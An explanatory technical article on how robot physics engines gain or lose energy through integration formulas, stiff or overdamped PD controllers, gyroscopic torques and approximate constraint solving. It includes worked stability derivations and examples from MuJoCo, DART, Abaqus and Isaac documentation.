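# Energy added by numerical integration and solver errors in robot simulation

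## How a robot simulator moves bodies forward in time

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a machine with particular masses, joints and motors would move. Engineers use simulators to test designs before building them, and researchers use them to train policies, the learned rules that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Training by trial and error is slow on a physical robot and liable to break it, so most of this training happens in simulation. The part of the simulator that applies the laws of mechanics is called the physics engine. Widely used engines include MuJoCo, DART and PhysX, which runs inside NVIDIA's simulators Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab.

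Real bodies move continuously, but an engine computes the robot's state only at separate instants, usually a few thousandths of a second apart, and uses a formula to get from one instant to the next. The interval between instants is the timestep, h. The force that keeps one foot from sinking into the floor depends on the forces at the other foot and at every joint between them. Many engines also approximate these contact and joint forces, by improving a guess rather than solving for them exactly.

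Both approximations introduce errors, some of which give the simulated robot more energy than its motors and surroundings supplied. These numerical errors are separate from faults in the model, such as a wrong friction coefficient or a motor without a torque limit, and can add energy even when every mass and coefficient is right.

### One physics step

The state of a simulated robot consists of its positions, q (the joint angles and the place and orientation of the body), and its velocities, v. From these the engine has to find the acceleration, a. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of that engine's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

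M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

M is the inertia, or how strongly each joint resists acceleration. The term c combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. The applied forces, τ, come from springs, dampers, motors and outside pushes. The constraint forces, f, hold joints together and stop solid bodies from passing through each other, and the matrix Jᵀ converts them into forces on the joints. The engine has or can directly compute every term except a and f. One step then runs as follows.

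1. The engine reads the positions and velocities and works out where each part of the robot is in space.
2. It compares the shapes of the bodies and lists every contact, with its location, its direction and the depth of any overlap.
3. It adds up gravity, the spring and damper forces and the motor forces, and computes the acceleration that the robot would have if nothing constrained it.
4. It solves for the constraint forces and corrects the acceleration accordingly.
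5. It multiplies the acceleration by h and adds the result to the velocities.
6. It multiplies the velocities by h and adds the result to the positions.

Engines differ in the details. According to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, DART updates the velocities before it solves the constraints, then corrects them with impulses (force multiplied by the time it acts) and updates the positions last. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that also uses impulses. It computes v⁺, the velocity at the end of the step, by setting M(v⁺ − v) equal to the constraint impulses plus h times the remaining forces.

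An engine that detects contacts only at these separate instants can miss what happens between them. A foot that reaches the floor halfway through a time step may be inside the floor by the next one. A fast or thin object can pass right through another. Similarly, most integrators (the formulas behind the last two items of the list) evaluate the spring and motor forces only once per time step, so they miss changes in those forces during the step.

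MuJoCo's built-in checks catch only gross failures. The *Simulation* chapter of its documentation describes how they reset the simulation when a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large. They don't cover energy, so a robot that gains a few joules per stride can run for a whole training session without raising a warning.

### Timestep and control step

The control step, the interval between two consecutive policy decisions, usually spans several physics timesteps. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to design robots and train them in Isaac Lab, with typical settings. Three of their four robots had a timestep of 0.005 seconds and 4 physics steps per policy decision. The fourth, an eight-motor machine that they also built, had a timestep of 0.002 seconds and 10 physics steps per decision.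 Both choices give a control step of 0.02 seconds, or 50 decisions per second. Isaac Lab's name for the number of physics steps per decision is "decimation" (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env_cfg*).

In such a set-up, the policy sends a target angle for each joint. The target stays fixed during the control step, but a low-level controller usually recomputes the motor torque at each physics step from the difference between the target and the current angle. The physics timestep therefore determines how long each torque is held constant, and the control step determines how soon the policy can react.

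The control step varies less than the timestep across published settings. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) reports a timestep of 0.005 seconds and 4 steps per command for a four-legged robot. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026), which simulates a human body driven by muscles, uses 10 steps of 0.002 seconds, citing the numerical stability of muscles and contacts. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoids, uses 20 steps of 0.001 seconds. All three make 50 decisions per second. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) runs both the physics and the motor controller at 60 steps per second, a timestep of almost 0.017 seconds.

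The longest of these timesteps is about seventeen times the shortest. No single value is correct for every robot, because the faster a robot's forces change, the shorter its timestep must be. MuJoCo's documentation describes the timestep as "perhaps the single most important parameter" that a user can adjust, and notes that the comfortable range depends on the model.

### Stiffness, damping and natural frequency

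Stiffness, k, is the force with which a spring pulls back per unit of stretch. A spring stretched by a distance x exerts the force −kx. Damping, b, is the resisting force per unit of speed, so a damper on a body moving at speed v exerts −bv. A mass m on a spring oscillates at the natural frequency

ω = √(k/m)

measured in radians per second, and one full oscillation takes 2π/ω seconds. For a rotating joint the same formula holds with rotational inertia in place of mass.

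Almost every robot model contains spring-like forces, because the usual low-level motor controller produces a torque proportional to the joint's distance from its target angle. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a humanoid whose knee controller has a stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian and an armature of 0.01 kilogram square metres. Armature is extra rotational inertia that represents the motor's rotor and gears. If the armature alone resisted the controller, the natural frequency would be √(150/0.01), or about 122 radians per second, and one oscillation would last 51 milliseconds. The study's timestep of 5 milliseconds would divide that oscillation into about ten parts. A timestep of 17 milliseconds would divide it into three, too few to follow the curve accurately. The leg's inertia makes the true oscillation slower,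 so this is a worst case for the joint. In numerical analysis, a force is called stiff when it changes so fast with position or velocity that the timestep barely resolves it.

### The energy balance

A moving body has kinetic energy, ½mv² for a mass m at speed v. Potential energy is energy stored by position: mgz for a mass at height z under gravity g, and ½kx² for a stretched spring. The mechanical energy E is the sum of the two over all parts of the robot. Over one step from E₀ to E₁, the energy residual R is

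R = (E₁ − E₀) − W_motor − W_outside + D

W_motor is the work done by the motors, and W_outside is the work done by outside forces other than gravity, which the potential energy already covers. D is the energy that damping, friction and inelastic impacts should turn into heat according to the model. Suppose a robot's mechanical energy rises by 5 joules while its motors do 3 joules of work, nothing pushes it, and its joints and feet should dissipate 1 joule. The residual is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 joules, which came from numerical error. A negative residual means that numerical error removed energy, which makes the motion sluggish.

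MuJoCo calculates energy only if the user turns that option on, and it does so before advancing the state. Like other derived quantities, the energy available after a step therefore still belongs to the state before it. Combining it with the new velocities produces a residual that comes only from mixing values from different times. A soft contact also stores energy in its overlap, as a spring does, and if a calculation leaves this energy out, an ordinary rebound will look like created energy.

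For a real machine the residual is zero, provided that the accounts include every force. The reason is easiest to see for one mass on a spring with a damper and a motor force F. Newton's law gives ma = F − kx − bv. Multiplying both sides by v and moving the spring term to the left gives

mva + kxv = Fv − bv²

The left side is the rate at which ½mv² + ½kx² changes. Energy therefore enters only through the motor, at the rate Fv, and leaves through the damper, at the rate bv². This argument assumes that the force, position and velocity are all evaluated at the same instant.

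In a simulation, the energy a spring takes from a body as it stretches generally does not equal the energy it returns as it shortens. Suppose a spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the engine computes its force at the start of each step and holds it constant while the body moves. If the body stretches the spring from 10 to 15 millimetres in one step, the constant force is 10 newtons and takes 0.050 joules from the body. A real spring would take 0.0625 joules, because its force increases as it stretches. When the body moves back from 15 to 10 millimetres in one step, the constant force is 15 newtons and returns 0.075 joules, whereas a real spring would return 0.0625. The body therefore gains 0.0125 joules in each direction compared with a body on a real spring.

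In general, the gain per step is ½k(Δx)², where Δx is the distance moved in the step. Because Δx is roughly speed times the timestep h, halving h cuts the gain per step to a quarter. Each second then has twice as many steps, so the gain per second falls by half. Not all engines gain energy at this rate, because their velocity and position updates can cancel part of the error or add to it.

### Why training favours long timesteps

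The obvious remedy is a shorter timestep, but NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Performance Optimization Handbook* notes that smaller physics steps make a simulation slower as well as more accurate. The slowdown hardly matters for a single simulation on a desktop computer, but it does in training, because a learning algorithm needs an enormous amount of simulated experience and each step takes computing time.

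The knee described above belongs to a humanoid that researchers trained by simulating 1,024 copies in parallel. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* reports about 368.6 million control steps for one training run. At 4 physics steps per control step, that is almost 1.5 billion physics steps, or 85 days of simulated time. With a timestep of 1 millisecond, the same 85 days would need 7.4 billion physics steps. Graphics processors make runs of this size practical. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) report up to 730,000 steps per second on one consumer card. But researchers seldom train only once, and the experiments for that software library alone took 715 runs.

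A second way to save time is to run fewer iterations of the constraint solver. Each iteration is one pass of improvement over the contact and joint forces, and it adds time to every one of those billions of steps. Fewer passes need not make the physics worse. Jia and colleagues start each solution from the forces of the previous step, which typically reduces the passes needed for stable stacks of objects from over 50 to fewer than 10. According to MuJoCo's documentation, 10 passes of a common method give a result practically indistinguishable from the exact one for typical robot models. Problems arise when a user caps the number of passes below what a particular configuration requires. Users of MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, sometimes impose such caps, and the documentation notes that the result then depends noticeably on the initial guess.

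A long timestep and a low cap can therefore be sensible choices, and if a simulated robot walks normally, a researcher has some reason to trust them. But the researcher has checked only the movements they happened to watch. A policy in training repeats whatever raised its reward, whether motors or numerical error supplied the energy. Over billions of steps, the learning algorithm also tries movements that no designer would have thought to check, so a gait can come to depend on an error too small or too rare to matter in ordinary use.

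Energy can enter at four places in the physics step. The first is the integration formula, which combines forces and motions from different instants. MuJoCo gives the example of fast-spinning, asymmetric bodies, which gain energy when an engine computes their gyroscopic forces using only the state at the start of the step. The second is stiff motor control, where the controller's torque lags behind the motion of the joint it is meant to hold. DART cautions that many control gains that are stable with a timestep of 1/1000 second are unstable at 1/60 second. The third is contact and overlap correction, when the push that separates two overlapping bodies adds more energy than the impact removed. The fourth is an unfinished constraint solution. An exact joint force does no net work on the two parts it holds together, because they do not move apart, but an approximate force can let them move apart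 and do work on them as they move.

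## How the integration formula adds energy

An integration formula uses the acceleration at only one or a few instants per step, and the choice of instants determines whether the computed motion gains energy, loses it or keeps it constant on average. A mass on an undamped spring is a good test because its true energy never changes, so any change in the computed energy is numerical error.

### The four formulas

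Let x₀ and v₀ be the position and velocity at the start of a step of length h, x₁ and v₁ those at its end, and a(x, v) the acceleration that the forces produce. Explicit Euler takes everything from the start of the step:

v₁ = v₀ + h a(x₀, v₀), x₁ = x₀ + h v₀

Semi-implicit Euler, also known as symplectic Euler or Euler-Cromer, moves the position with the new velocity instead of the old one:

v₁ = v₀ + h a(x₀, v₀), x₁ = x₀ + h v₁

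Implicit Euler takes the acceleration from the end of the step as well:

v₁ = v₀ + h a(x₁, v₁), x₁ = x₀ + h v₁

Here x₁ and v₁ stand on both sides, so the engine has to solve an equation to find them.

Fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4) averages four samples. Write y for position and velocity together, and f(y) for their rates of change, which are velocity and acceleration. RK4 samples f once at the start of the step, twice at the middle and once at the end, using each sample to estimate where to take the next:

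s₁ = f(y₀), s₂ = f(y₀ + ½h s₁), s₃ = f(y₀ + ½h s₂), s₄ = f(y₀ + h s₃)

y₁ = y₀ + (h/6)(s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₃ + s₄)

Robot simulators mostly use semi-implicit Euler. A comparison of RaiSim, Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART by the research group Legged Robotics, made before RaiSim was released, lists it for all five. MuJoCo also offers RK4 but not explicit Euler, which its documentation describes as strictly worse than the semi-implicit form. An engine that uses semi-implicit Euler may still behave like explicit Euler for damping and gyroscopic forces, if it computes them from the velocity at the start of the step.

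### Explicit Euler gains energy at every step

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the acceleration is −ω²x, where ω = √(k/m) is the natural frequency. Explicit Euler then gives v₁ = v₀ − hω²x₀ and x₁ = x₀ + hv₀, and the energy at the end of the step is

E₁ = ½m(v₀ − hω²x₀)² + ½k(x₀ + hv₀)²

Multiplying out the first square produces a term −hkx₀v₀, and the second produces +hkx₀v₀. These cancel, leaving

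E₁ = E₀ + ½k(hv₀)² + ½m(hω²x₀)² = (1 + h²ω²)E₀

The mass moves a distance Δx = hv₀ during the step, so the first added term is ½k(Δx)², the energy added by holding the spring force constant while the mass moves. The second is the corresponding kinetic energy term, ½m(Δv)², where Δv is the change in velocity. Both terms are squares, so the energy rises whichever way the mass is moving.

On a graph with ωx on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the true motion follows a circle whose radius increases with energy. Each explicit Euler step moves along the tangent to the current circle, so it ends on a larger circle, and the next step starts from there.

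A mass of 1 kilogram on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre has a natural frequency of 100 radians per second. With a timestep of 1 millisecond, hω is 0.1 and the energy grows by 1% per step, even though the resolution of about 63 steps per oscillation seems ample. After one second, or 1,000 steps, the energy has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, about 21,000. If the mass started with a stretch of 1 millimetre and 0.005 joules, it now oscillates with an amplitude of about 145 millimetres and has about 105 joules.

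A shorter timestep slows the growth but doesn't stop it. For small hω, the energy grows by a factor of roughly exp(hω²t) over a time t. At a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, the same mass's energy still grows by 170% in a second, and limiting the growth to 1% would take a timestep of one microsecond. IPPP Durham's lecture notes *Harmonic motion* derive the same growth for a pendulum with small swings and conclude that the method must fail for this pendulum at any timestep.

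The textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments* simulates a planet orbiting the sun, and explicit Euler's energy error there grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially. The computed orbit still spirals outwards. With semi-implicit Euler, the orbit doesn't spiral even when the timestep is 100 times longer, although the method distorts the ellipse and makes it rotate around the sun.

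Real damping can hide the energy gain. If a damper with coefficient b is added to the spring, explicit Euler's oscillation settles only if b is greater than hk. In the example, hk is 10 newton-seconds per metre. A damper with that coefficient should remove more than 99.99% of the energy within a second, but the simulated mass would oscillate indefinitely at the same amplitude. The motion would look like that of a correctly simulated undamped spring, because the formula adds energy as fast as the damper removes it.

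### Semi-implicit Euler keeps the error bounded up to hω = 2

Semi-implicit Euler needs no more computation than explicit Euler, but its energy behaves quite differently. With v₁ = v₀ − hω²x₀ and x₁ = x₀ + hv₁, the change over a step is

E₁ − E₀ = ½hk(x₁v₁ − x₀v₀)

When successive steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel. The error after a million steps therefore depends only on where the mass is now and where it started, and over a full oscillation it returns to nearly zero. Put another way, the formula exactly conserves the quantity

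S = ½mv² + ½kx² − ½hkxv

which differs from the true energy by its last term.

That term explains the stability limit. For a given energy, the product xv is largest when the kinetic and potential energies are equal, and the term then amounts to hω/2 times the energy. If hω is below 2, the term is always smaller than the energy, so a constant S limits both position and velocity, and the computed points lie on an ellipse in a graph of velocity against position. If hω exceeds 2, points with the same S lie on a hyperbola, and position and velocity can both grow without limit while S stays constant. *On the Nonlinear Stability of Symplectic Integrators* (McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel, 2001) describes this change from ellipses to hyperbolas for the leapfrog method, which is closely related to semi-implicit Euler and has the same limit.

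If the 1-kilogram mass starts from rest, its energy at a timestep of 1 millisecond stays within about 5% of the initial value however long the simulation runs. Longer timesteps allow larger swings. At 10 milliseconds, hω is 1, and a mass released from rest at a stretch of 10 millimetres starts with 0.5 joules. After one step it is at zero stretch, moving at −1 metre per second, and has the same energy. After two steps it is at −10 millimetres and moving at the same velocity, so it has 1.0 joule. After three steps it is at rest at −10 millimetres, with 0.5 joules again. The simulation is stable, but its energy doubles and halves twice in every oscillation.

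Much of the fluctuation at short timesteps comes from pairing a position with a velocity from a slightly different time. *Explicit dynamic analysis*, part of the manual for Abaqus, a program that simulates deforming structures, describes a rule that calculates velocities at the middle of each step and positions at its ends. For a spring, this rule produces the same sequence of positions as semi-implicit Euler. Averaging the mid-step velocities just before and after a position gives a velocity for the same time as that position. In the 1-millisecond example, this reduces the energy fluctuation from about 5% to 0.25%.

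Above the limit, the energy grows much faster than it does with explicit Euler at a short timestep. To find the rate, look for a motion that one step multiplies by a constant λ. Inserting this into the two updates gives

λ² − (2 − h²ω²)λ + 1 = 0

At hω = 2.1 the solutions are −1.88 and −0.53. The −1.88 solution soon dominates, and because energy depends on the squares of position and velocity, the energy grows by a factor of 1.88², or about 3.5, per step. The 1-kilogram mass reaches hω = 2.1 at a timestep of 21 milliseconds, and its energy then grows about 300,000-fold in ten steps. Because the dominant solution is negative, the mass lands on the opposite side of its rest position at every step, farther out each time. The onset is abrupt, with energy already growing by half per step at hω = 2.01.

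At the limit, one oscillation spans only about three steps. Catto (2015), in *Numerical Methods*, a talk for game developers, simulated a spring at several frequencies with a fixed timestep. The motion stayed bounded at hω = 1.6, although it no longer resembled the true motion, and diverged at 2.4. He recommends at least four steps per oscillation. This prevents divergence, but with exactly four steps the energy can still reach more than four times its starting value before it falls back.

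In a model with many springs and bodies, the fastest oscillation determines the largest stable timestep. A single light part on a stiff spring can therefore make the simulation of a whole robot diverge. Motor controllers act as springs too, so the same limit applies to them. Deformable solids have extremely fast oscillations, which require very short timesteps. Abaqus' *Definition of the stability limit* gives an example where a mesh with 5-millimetre elements, in a material where sound travels at 5,000 metres per second, needs a timestep of about one microsecond.

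The limit of 2 is exact only for a spring whose force is proportional to its stretch. McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel also studied the Hénon-Heiles system, a standard test problem in which a mass moves in a bowl-shaped energy landscape with three low points in its rim. Close to the bottom of the bowl, the linear analysis allows a timestep of up to 2 in the problem's units, but the leapfrog method lost stability at about 0.9. They also found that a mass with exactly the energy at which escape becomes possible can leave the bowl at any timestep, because even a tiny energy error may carry it over the rim. A robot with moving joints is also nonlinear, so it is unwise to simulate one with hω just below 2.

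Semi-implicit Euler's cancellation also requires the same spring to act throughout the oscillation. A contact, which pushes but never pulls, interrupts it partway.

### Implicit Euler removes energy, and RK4 does so slightly

Implicit Euler on a spring is explicit Euler run backwards, as Catto points out. Rearranging v₁ = v₀ − hω²x₁ and x₁ = x₀ + hv₁ gives

v₀ = v₁ + hω²x₁, x₀ = x₁ − hv₁

These are explicit Euler's equations for a step of −h from the end of the interval to its start. The explicit result therefore applies in reverse, E₀ = (1 + h²ω²)E₁, or

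E₁ = E₀ / (1 + h²ω²)

The energy falls at every step, whatever the size of the timestep, so an undamped spring can't diverge. This loss, which Catto calls numerical damping, is not part of the model. In the 1-millisecond example, the mass loses almost all its energy in the first second, as though it were attached to a damper of about hk, or 10 newton-seconds per metre. The step also takes more computation, because forces that depend nonlinearly on position or velocity turn the update into a nonlinear equation.

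For RK4, multiplying out the four samples gives an energy factor per step of

1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576

The last term overtakes the middle one when (hω)² exceeds 8, so RK4 is stable on an undamped spring up to hω = √8, or about 2.83. Below that limit it loses energy at each step, about one part in 70 million at hω = 0.1 and three quarters at hω = 2.45.

| Formula | Energy factor per step | Energy after 1 second in the example, relative to the start | Stability limit on an undamped spring |
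|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 + h²ω² | about 21,000 | unstable at every timestep |
| Semi-implicit Euler | varies around 1 | between 0.95 and 1.05 | hω < 2 |
| Implicit Euler | 1/(1 + h²ω²) | about 0.00005 | stable at every timestep |
| RK4 | 1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576 | about 0.99999 | hω < 2.83 |

RK4 has a higher stability limit per step, but it evaluates the forces four times in each step. With the same number of evaluations, semi-implicit Euler could take four steps, each a quarter as long, and remain stable for springs that oscillate almost three times as fast as RK4 can handle. *Mechanical Models II*, the manual of the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, warns that explicit Euler, semi-implicit Euler and RK4 are all likely to become unstable for stiff systems unless the timestep is extremely small. ArtiSynth uses a form of implicit Euler by default.

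### Damping that adds energy

A damper can add energy in a simulation that computes its force from the velocity at the start of the step. Consider a body with a damper and no spring. One step gives

v₁ = (1 − hb/m)v₀

If hb/m is less than 1, the body slows down as it should. If it is between 1 and 2, the body reverses direction but still loses speed. If it is above 2, the body reverses direction and gains speed. Suppose a 1-kilogram body moves at 1 metre per second with b = 2,500 newton-seconds per metre and a timestep of 1 millisecond. After one step, its velocity is −1.5 metres per second, and its kinetic energy has risen from 0.5 to 1.125 joules. The force was correct at the start of the step, but the engine kept applying it in full even after the body had stopped. A real damper's force would have faded as the body slowed.

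With a spring as well, semi-implicit Euler gives

v₁ = v₀ − h(ω²x₀ + bv₀/m), x₁ = x₀ + hv₁

Stability ends at the timestep where a step can exactly reverse the state, so that x₁ = −x₀ and v₁ = −v₀. The position update then requires v₀ = 2x₀/h, and the velocity update requires 2v₀ = hω²x₀ + hbv₀/m. Putting the first into the second and multiplying by h/x₀ gives 4 = h²ω² + 2hb/m. The simulation is therefore stable if

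h²ω² + 2hb/m < 4

Oscillations that do not change sign at every step do not grow here, because damping shrinks them. Without damping, the condition reduces to hω < 2, and without a spring, it reduces to hb/m < 2.

Increasing the damping coefficient b reduces the largest stable timestep. Without damping, the 1-kilogram mass on its 10,000-newton-per-metre spring is stable up to a timestep of 20 milliseconds. Critical damping, the least that stops the mass from oscillating, is 2√(km), or 200 newton-seconds per metre. With that damping and a 10-millisecond timestep, the left side of the condition is 1 + 4 = 5, which exceeds the limit of 4. The simulation diverges, and the energy soon grows about 2.6-fold per step. An engineer who raised the damping to suppress the vibration would make it worse.

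Makers of structural simulation programs know the condition in another form. Abaqus gives the longest stable timestep as

h = (2/ω)(√(1 + ξ²) − ξ)

where ξ is the damping as a fraction of critical damping. Substituting b = 2ξmω into the condition above and solving for h leads to the same formula. At critical damping it cuts the limit from hω = 2 to 0.83. Abaqus comments that damping always lowers the limit, "perhaps contrary to engineering intuition". Itasca's *Dynamic Formulation*, a manual for software that simulates soil and rock, uses the same expression for damping that rises with stiffness and credits it to Belytschko (1983).

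Damping raises the limit instead of lowering it if the damping force is computed from the velocity at the end of the step. The velocity update becomes v₁ = v₀ − h(ω²x₀ + bv₁/m), and the same argument gives h²ω² < 4 + 2hb/m. The choice of engine can therefore affect whether a strongly damped joint is safe at a given timestep. Slides from ROSCon (2014), a conference for robot software developers, listed implicit joint damping for DART and Simbody and explicit joint damping for Bullet. ODE used explicit damping by default, but the presenter's team maintained a modified copy with implicit damping.

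### Tumbling bodies

A simulated body can gain energy even without a spring or damper. When a box with three unequal sides is thrown, it tumbles, and its angular velocity keeps changing although no external torque acts on it. The change comes from the gyroscopic torque, which arises because the rotation axis of such a body generally isn't aligned with its angular momentum.

Every rigid body has three perpendicular principal axes, about each of which it can spin without wobbling. For a box they run parallel to the edges. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be the inertias about these axes and Ω₁, Ω₂ and Ω₃ the components of the angular velocity along them. (Ω is the speed of spinning, whereas ω remains the natural frequency of a spring.) With no outside torque, the angular accelerations α obey Euler's equations:

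I₁α₁ = (I₂ − I₃)Ω₂Ω₃

I₂α₂ = (I₃ − I₁)Ω₃Ω₁

I₃α₃ = (I₁ − I₂)Ω₁Ω₂

The kinetic energy is T = ½(I₁Ω₁² + I₂Ω₂² + I₃Ω₃²). It changes at the rate I₁Ω₁α₁ + I₂Ω₂α₂ + I₃Ω₃α₃, and inserting the equations turns this into Ω₁Ω₂Ω₃ times

(I₂ − I₃) + (I₃ − I₁) + (I₁ − I₂) = 0

A real tumbling body therefore keeps its kinetic energy.

Now let the engine update each component explicitly, adding hα computed at the start of the step. The energy after the step, T′, is

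T′ = T + h(I₁Ω₁α₁ + I₂Ω₂α₂ + I₃Ω₃α₃) + ½h²(I₁α₁² + I₂α₂² + I₃α₃²)

The term in h is zero by the argument just given. The term in h² is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so the step adds energy unless all three accelerations are zero, which means that the body spins about a principal axis.

A body with moments of inertia of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻³ kilogram square metres, rotating at 10 radians per second about each axis, has a kinetic energy of 0.3 joules. Euler's equations give angular accelerations of −100, 100 and −33.3 radians per second squared. With a timestep h of 5 milliseconds, the term in h² adds 0.00042 joules, or about 0.14%, in one step, and there are 200 steps in each simulated second.

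The more energy the system has, the more it gains at each step. On a spring, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by the same factor at every step. For a tumbling body, the relative gain per step is proportional to the square of the angular speed, so it rises as the body gains energy. A body spinning twice as fast in the same way gains 0.56% per step. Starting close to the principal axis with the largest or smallest inertia does little to prevent this, because a slight wobble about such an axis is an oscillation, and explicit updating amplifies it as it does a spring's oscillation.

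Semi-implicit Euler doesn't fix this, because it computes the gyroscopic torque from the old angular velocity, even though it uses the new one to turn the body. Catto's simulation of a spinning capsule blew up under semi-implicit Euler. In a second test, he reproduced the tumbling of an object filmed on the International Space Station, and its kinetic energy grew without bound when he used an explicit gyroscopic torque.

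ODE, an engine widely used in robotics research, had the same fault. According to a patch on SourceForge, which hosted its code, bodies with unequal principal inertias gained energy whenever the gyroscopic setting was on, as it was by default. The developer replaced the explicit torque with an implicit one and wrote that the old method was "not usable for freely rotating bodies". In slides from ROSCon, the first benchmark for comparing engines was a floating box with sides in the ratio 1:4:9, initially spun mostly about the axis of its middle-length side so that it would tumble.

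Many engines have avoided this energy gain by leaving out the gyroscopic torque. According to Catto, this also stops objects from tumbling. His test object just kept spinning, and in the game Diablo 3 a creature's slender staff spun more than it should have. When he computed the torque implicitly, the object tumbled again but lost energy over time.

### Chains of linked pendulums

In a chain of pendulums, each link exerts forces on its neighbours that depend on products of their velocities. A swinging lower link, for example, pulls outward on the link above it with a force proportional to the square of its speed. Like gyroscopic torque, these forces transfer energy between parts of the motion without adding to the total, but only if they change together with the positions and velocities. An engine that holds them constant through a step introduces an energy error, which is largest when a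 link swings round rapidly and the forces change quickly.

For a chain with joint acceleration vector a and inertia M, an explicit velocity update again adds the positive term ½h²aᵀMa to the kinetic energy. Unlike the inertia of a free body, M changes as the links move relative to each other. This adds further errors of the same size, some of which may be negative, so a chain does not necessarily gain energy at every step.

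For the same reasons, semi-implicit Euler's energy errors no longer cancel on a chain described by joint angles. The cancellation on a spring relies on a force that depends only on position and a mass that doesn't change, and the chain has neither. MuJoCo's documentation notes that a comparable class of structure-preserving integrators has to be implicit when the inertia depends on the configuration, and it includes a pendulum mechanism that diverges quickly under semi-implicit Euler. A robot arm or leg is also a chain of links. It usually moves more slowly and has more damping than a free pendulum, so it gains less energy, but a policy that learns to flail the robot's limbs produces the fast movements in which these errors grow.

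### Accuracy, stability and energy conservation

Accuracy, stability and energy conservation are easy to confuse, but an integrator can have one without the others. An integrator is accurate if the computed motion is close to the true motion at a given timestep. It is stable if the computed motion stays bounded when the true motion does. It conserves energy if the computed energy stays constant, or at least close to its initial value, when the model has no source or loss of energy.

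Explicit, semi-implicit and implicit Euler are all first-order accurate, so halving the timestep roughly halves their error over a fixed interval. But explicit Euler gains energy, implicit Euler loses it, and semi-implicit Euler does neither on average. Order of accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether a method gains or loses energy. A higher-order method isn't always better, either. For rotating rigid bodies, Buss (2001) found that a third-order method designed to conserve energy behaved better in experiments than a fourth-order one.

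A stable method can still produce large errors. Implicit Euler never diverges on a spring, but it damps the motion until a mass that should oscillate forever comes to rest. Semi-implicit Euler is stable at hω = 1, but its energy repeatedly doubles and halves.

A simulation can get the timing of a motion wrong even when its average energy doesn't drift. At hω = 0.1, semi-implicit Euler makes the mass oscillate about 0.04% too fast, so after 38 seconds the computed mass is a quarter of an oscillation ahead of the real one. For a robot that has to catch or strike something, this timing error could matter more than a small energy error.

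In *Stability of rigid body motion through an extended intermediate axis theorem*, Leine, Capobianco and colleagues (2021) proved that a rockfall simulator's formula for rotating rocks conserves kinetic energy exactly during free flight. They then simulated a box of 3 by 2 by 1 metres that started with a tiny disturbance, spinning at 10 radians per second about the axis with the largest inertia. A real body would keep spinning about that axis. With a timestep of 10 milliseconds, the simulated box stopped spinning about it after about 10 seconds and ended up spinning about the axis with the smallest inertia. Its energy was unchanged, but going by the paper's inertias, it had lost almost 40% of its angular momentum, which should stay constant in free flight.

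Flat rocks often roll downhill on edge like wheels, which carries them farther. Because of the error, the simulator could not sustain this motion and underestimated how far such rocks travel. An energy check would not have detected the error in the rotation formula. The replacement that Leine and colleagues propose conserves both energy and angular momentum but takes about twice the computing time.

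## Motor controllers too stiff for the timestep

The low-level controller that makes a motor act like a spring is usually a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes

torque = kp × (target angle − angle) − kd × angular velocity

The proportional gain, kp, pulls the joint towards its target as a spring of that stiffness would, and the derivative gain, kd, resists motion as a damper would. Isaac Sim simply labels the two gains stiffness and damping, according to NVIDIA's *Gain Tuner Extension*. They therefore count towards the stability condition for a damped spring. With rotational inertia I in place of mass, a joint under semi-implicit Euler is stable if

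h²kp/I + 2h kd/I < 4

This assumes that the simulator recomputes the torque at every timestep, from the angle and velocity at the start of the step.

### A joint that diverges at 5 milliseconds

For a joint with an inertia of 0.01 kilogram square metres, kp = 100 newton-metres per radian, kd = 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian and a timestep of 5 milliseconds, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 5. The total of 5.25 exceeds the limit of 4, so the joint diverges. After a small disturbance, it crosses to the opposite side of its target at every step. Its distance from the target soon grows by a factor of 1.66 per step, and its energy by a factor of about 2.7.

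Damping causes nearly all of the excess. The joint's natural frequency is 100 radians per second, so hω is only 0.5, a quarter of the limit for an undamped spring. But kd is 2.5 times the critical damping value of 2, and reducing it to 2 would lower the total to 2.25.

The joint gains energy because the braking torque continues after the joint has stopped, as happens with any body whose damper is too strong for the timestep. If the joint passes its target at 1 radian per second, it ends the step moving backwards at 1.5 radians per second, and its kinetic energy rises from 5 to 11.25 millijoules.

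An energy balance counts this gain as motor work because the motor torque did push the joint, so a residual that subtracts all motor work will not include it. To detect the gain, the calculation has to treat the controller as a spring and damper, with ½kp × (angle error)² as stored energy and kd × (angular velocity)² as the rate of dissipation. The damping torque added 6.25 millijoules here, although a damper should only remove energy.

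A physical robot would also shake if its controller held each torque for 5 milliseconds. Real motor controllers avoid this by updating faster, often 1,000 to 10,000 times per second according to NVIDIA's *Tips*, a page of advice on simulated motors. The simulated controller updates only 200 times per second, and its gains may be suited to a faster controller.

If the model limits the motor torque, the joint vibrates instead of diverging. The limit keeps the energy bounded, but the controller still alternately adds and removes energy. With a limit of 25 newton-metres, the joint in the example can swing back and forth indefinitely at 6.25 radians per second, reversing at every step. The movement spans less than two degrees and repeats 100 times per second. NVIDIA describes visible vibration faster than a joint's natural frequency as an almost certain sign of too little armature or too long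 a timestep.

### Why light links fail first

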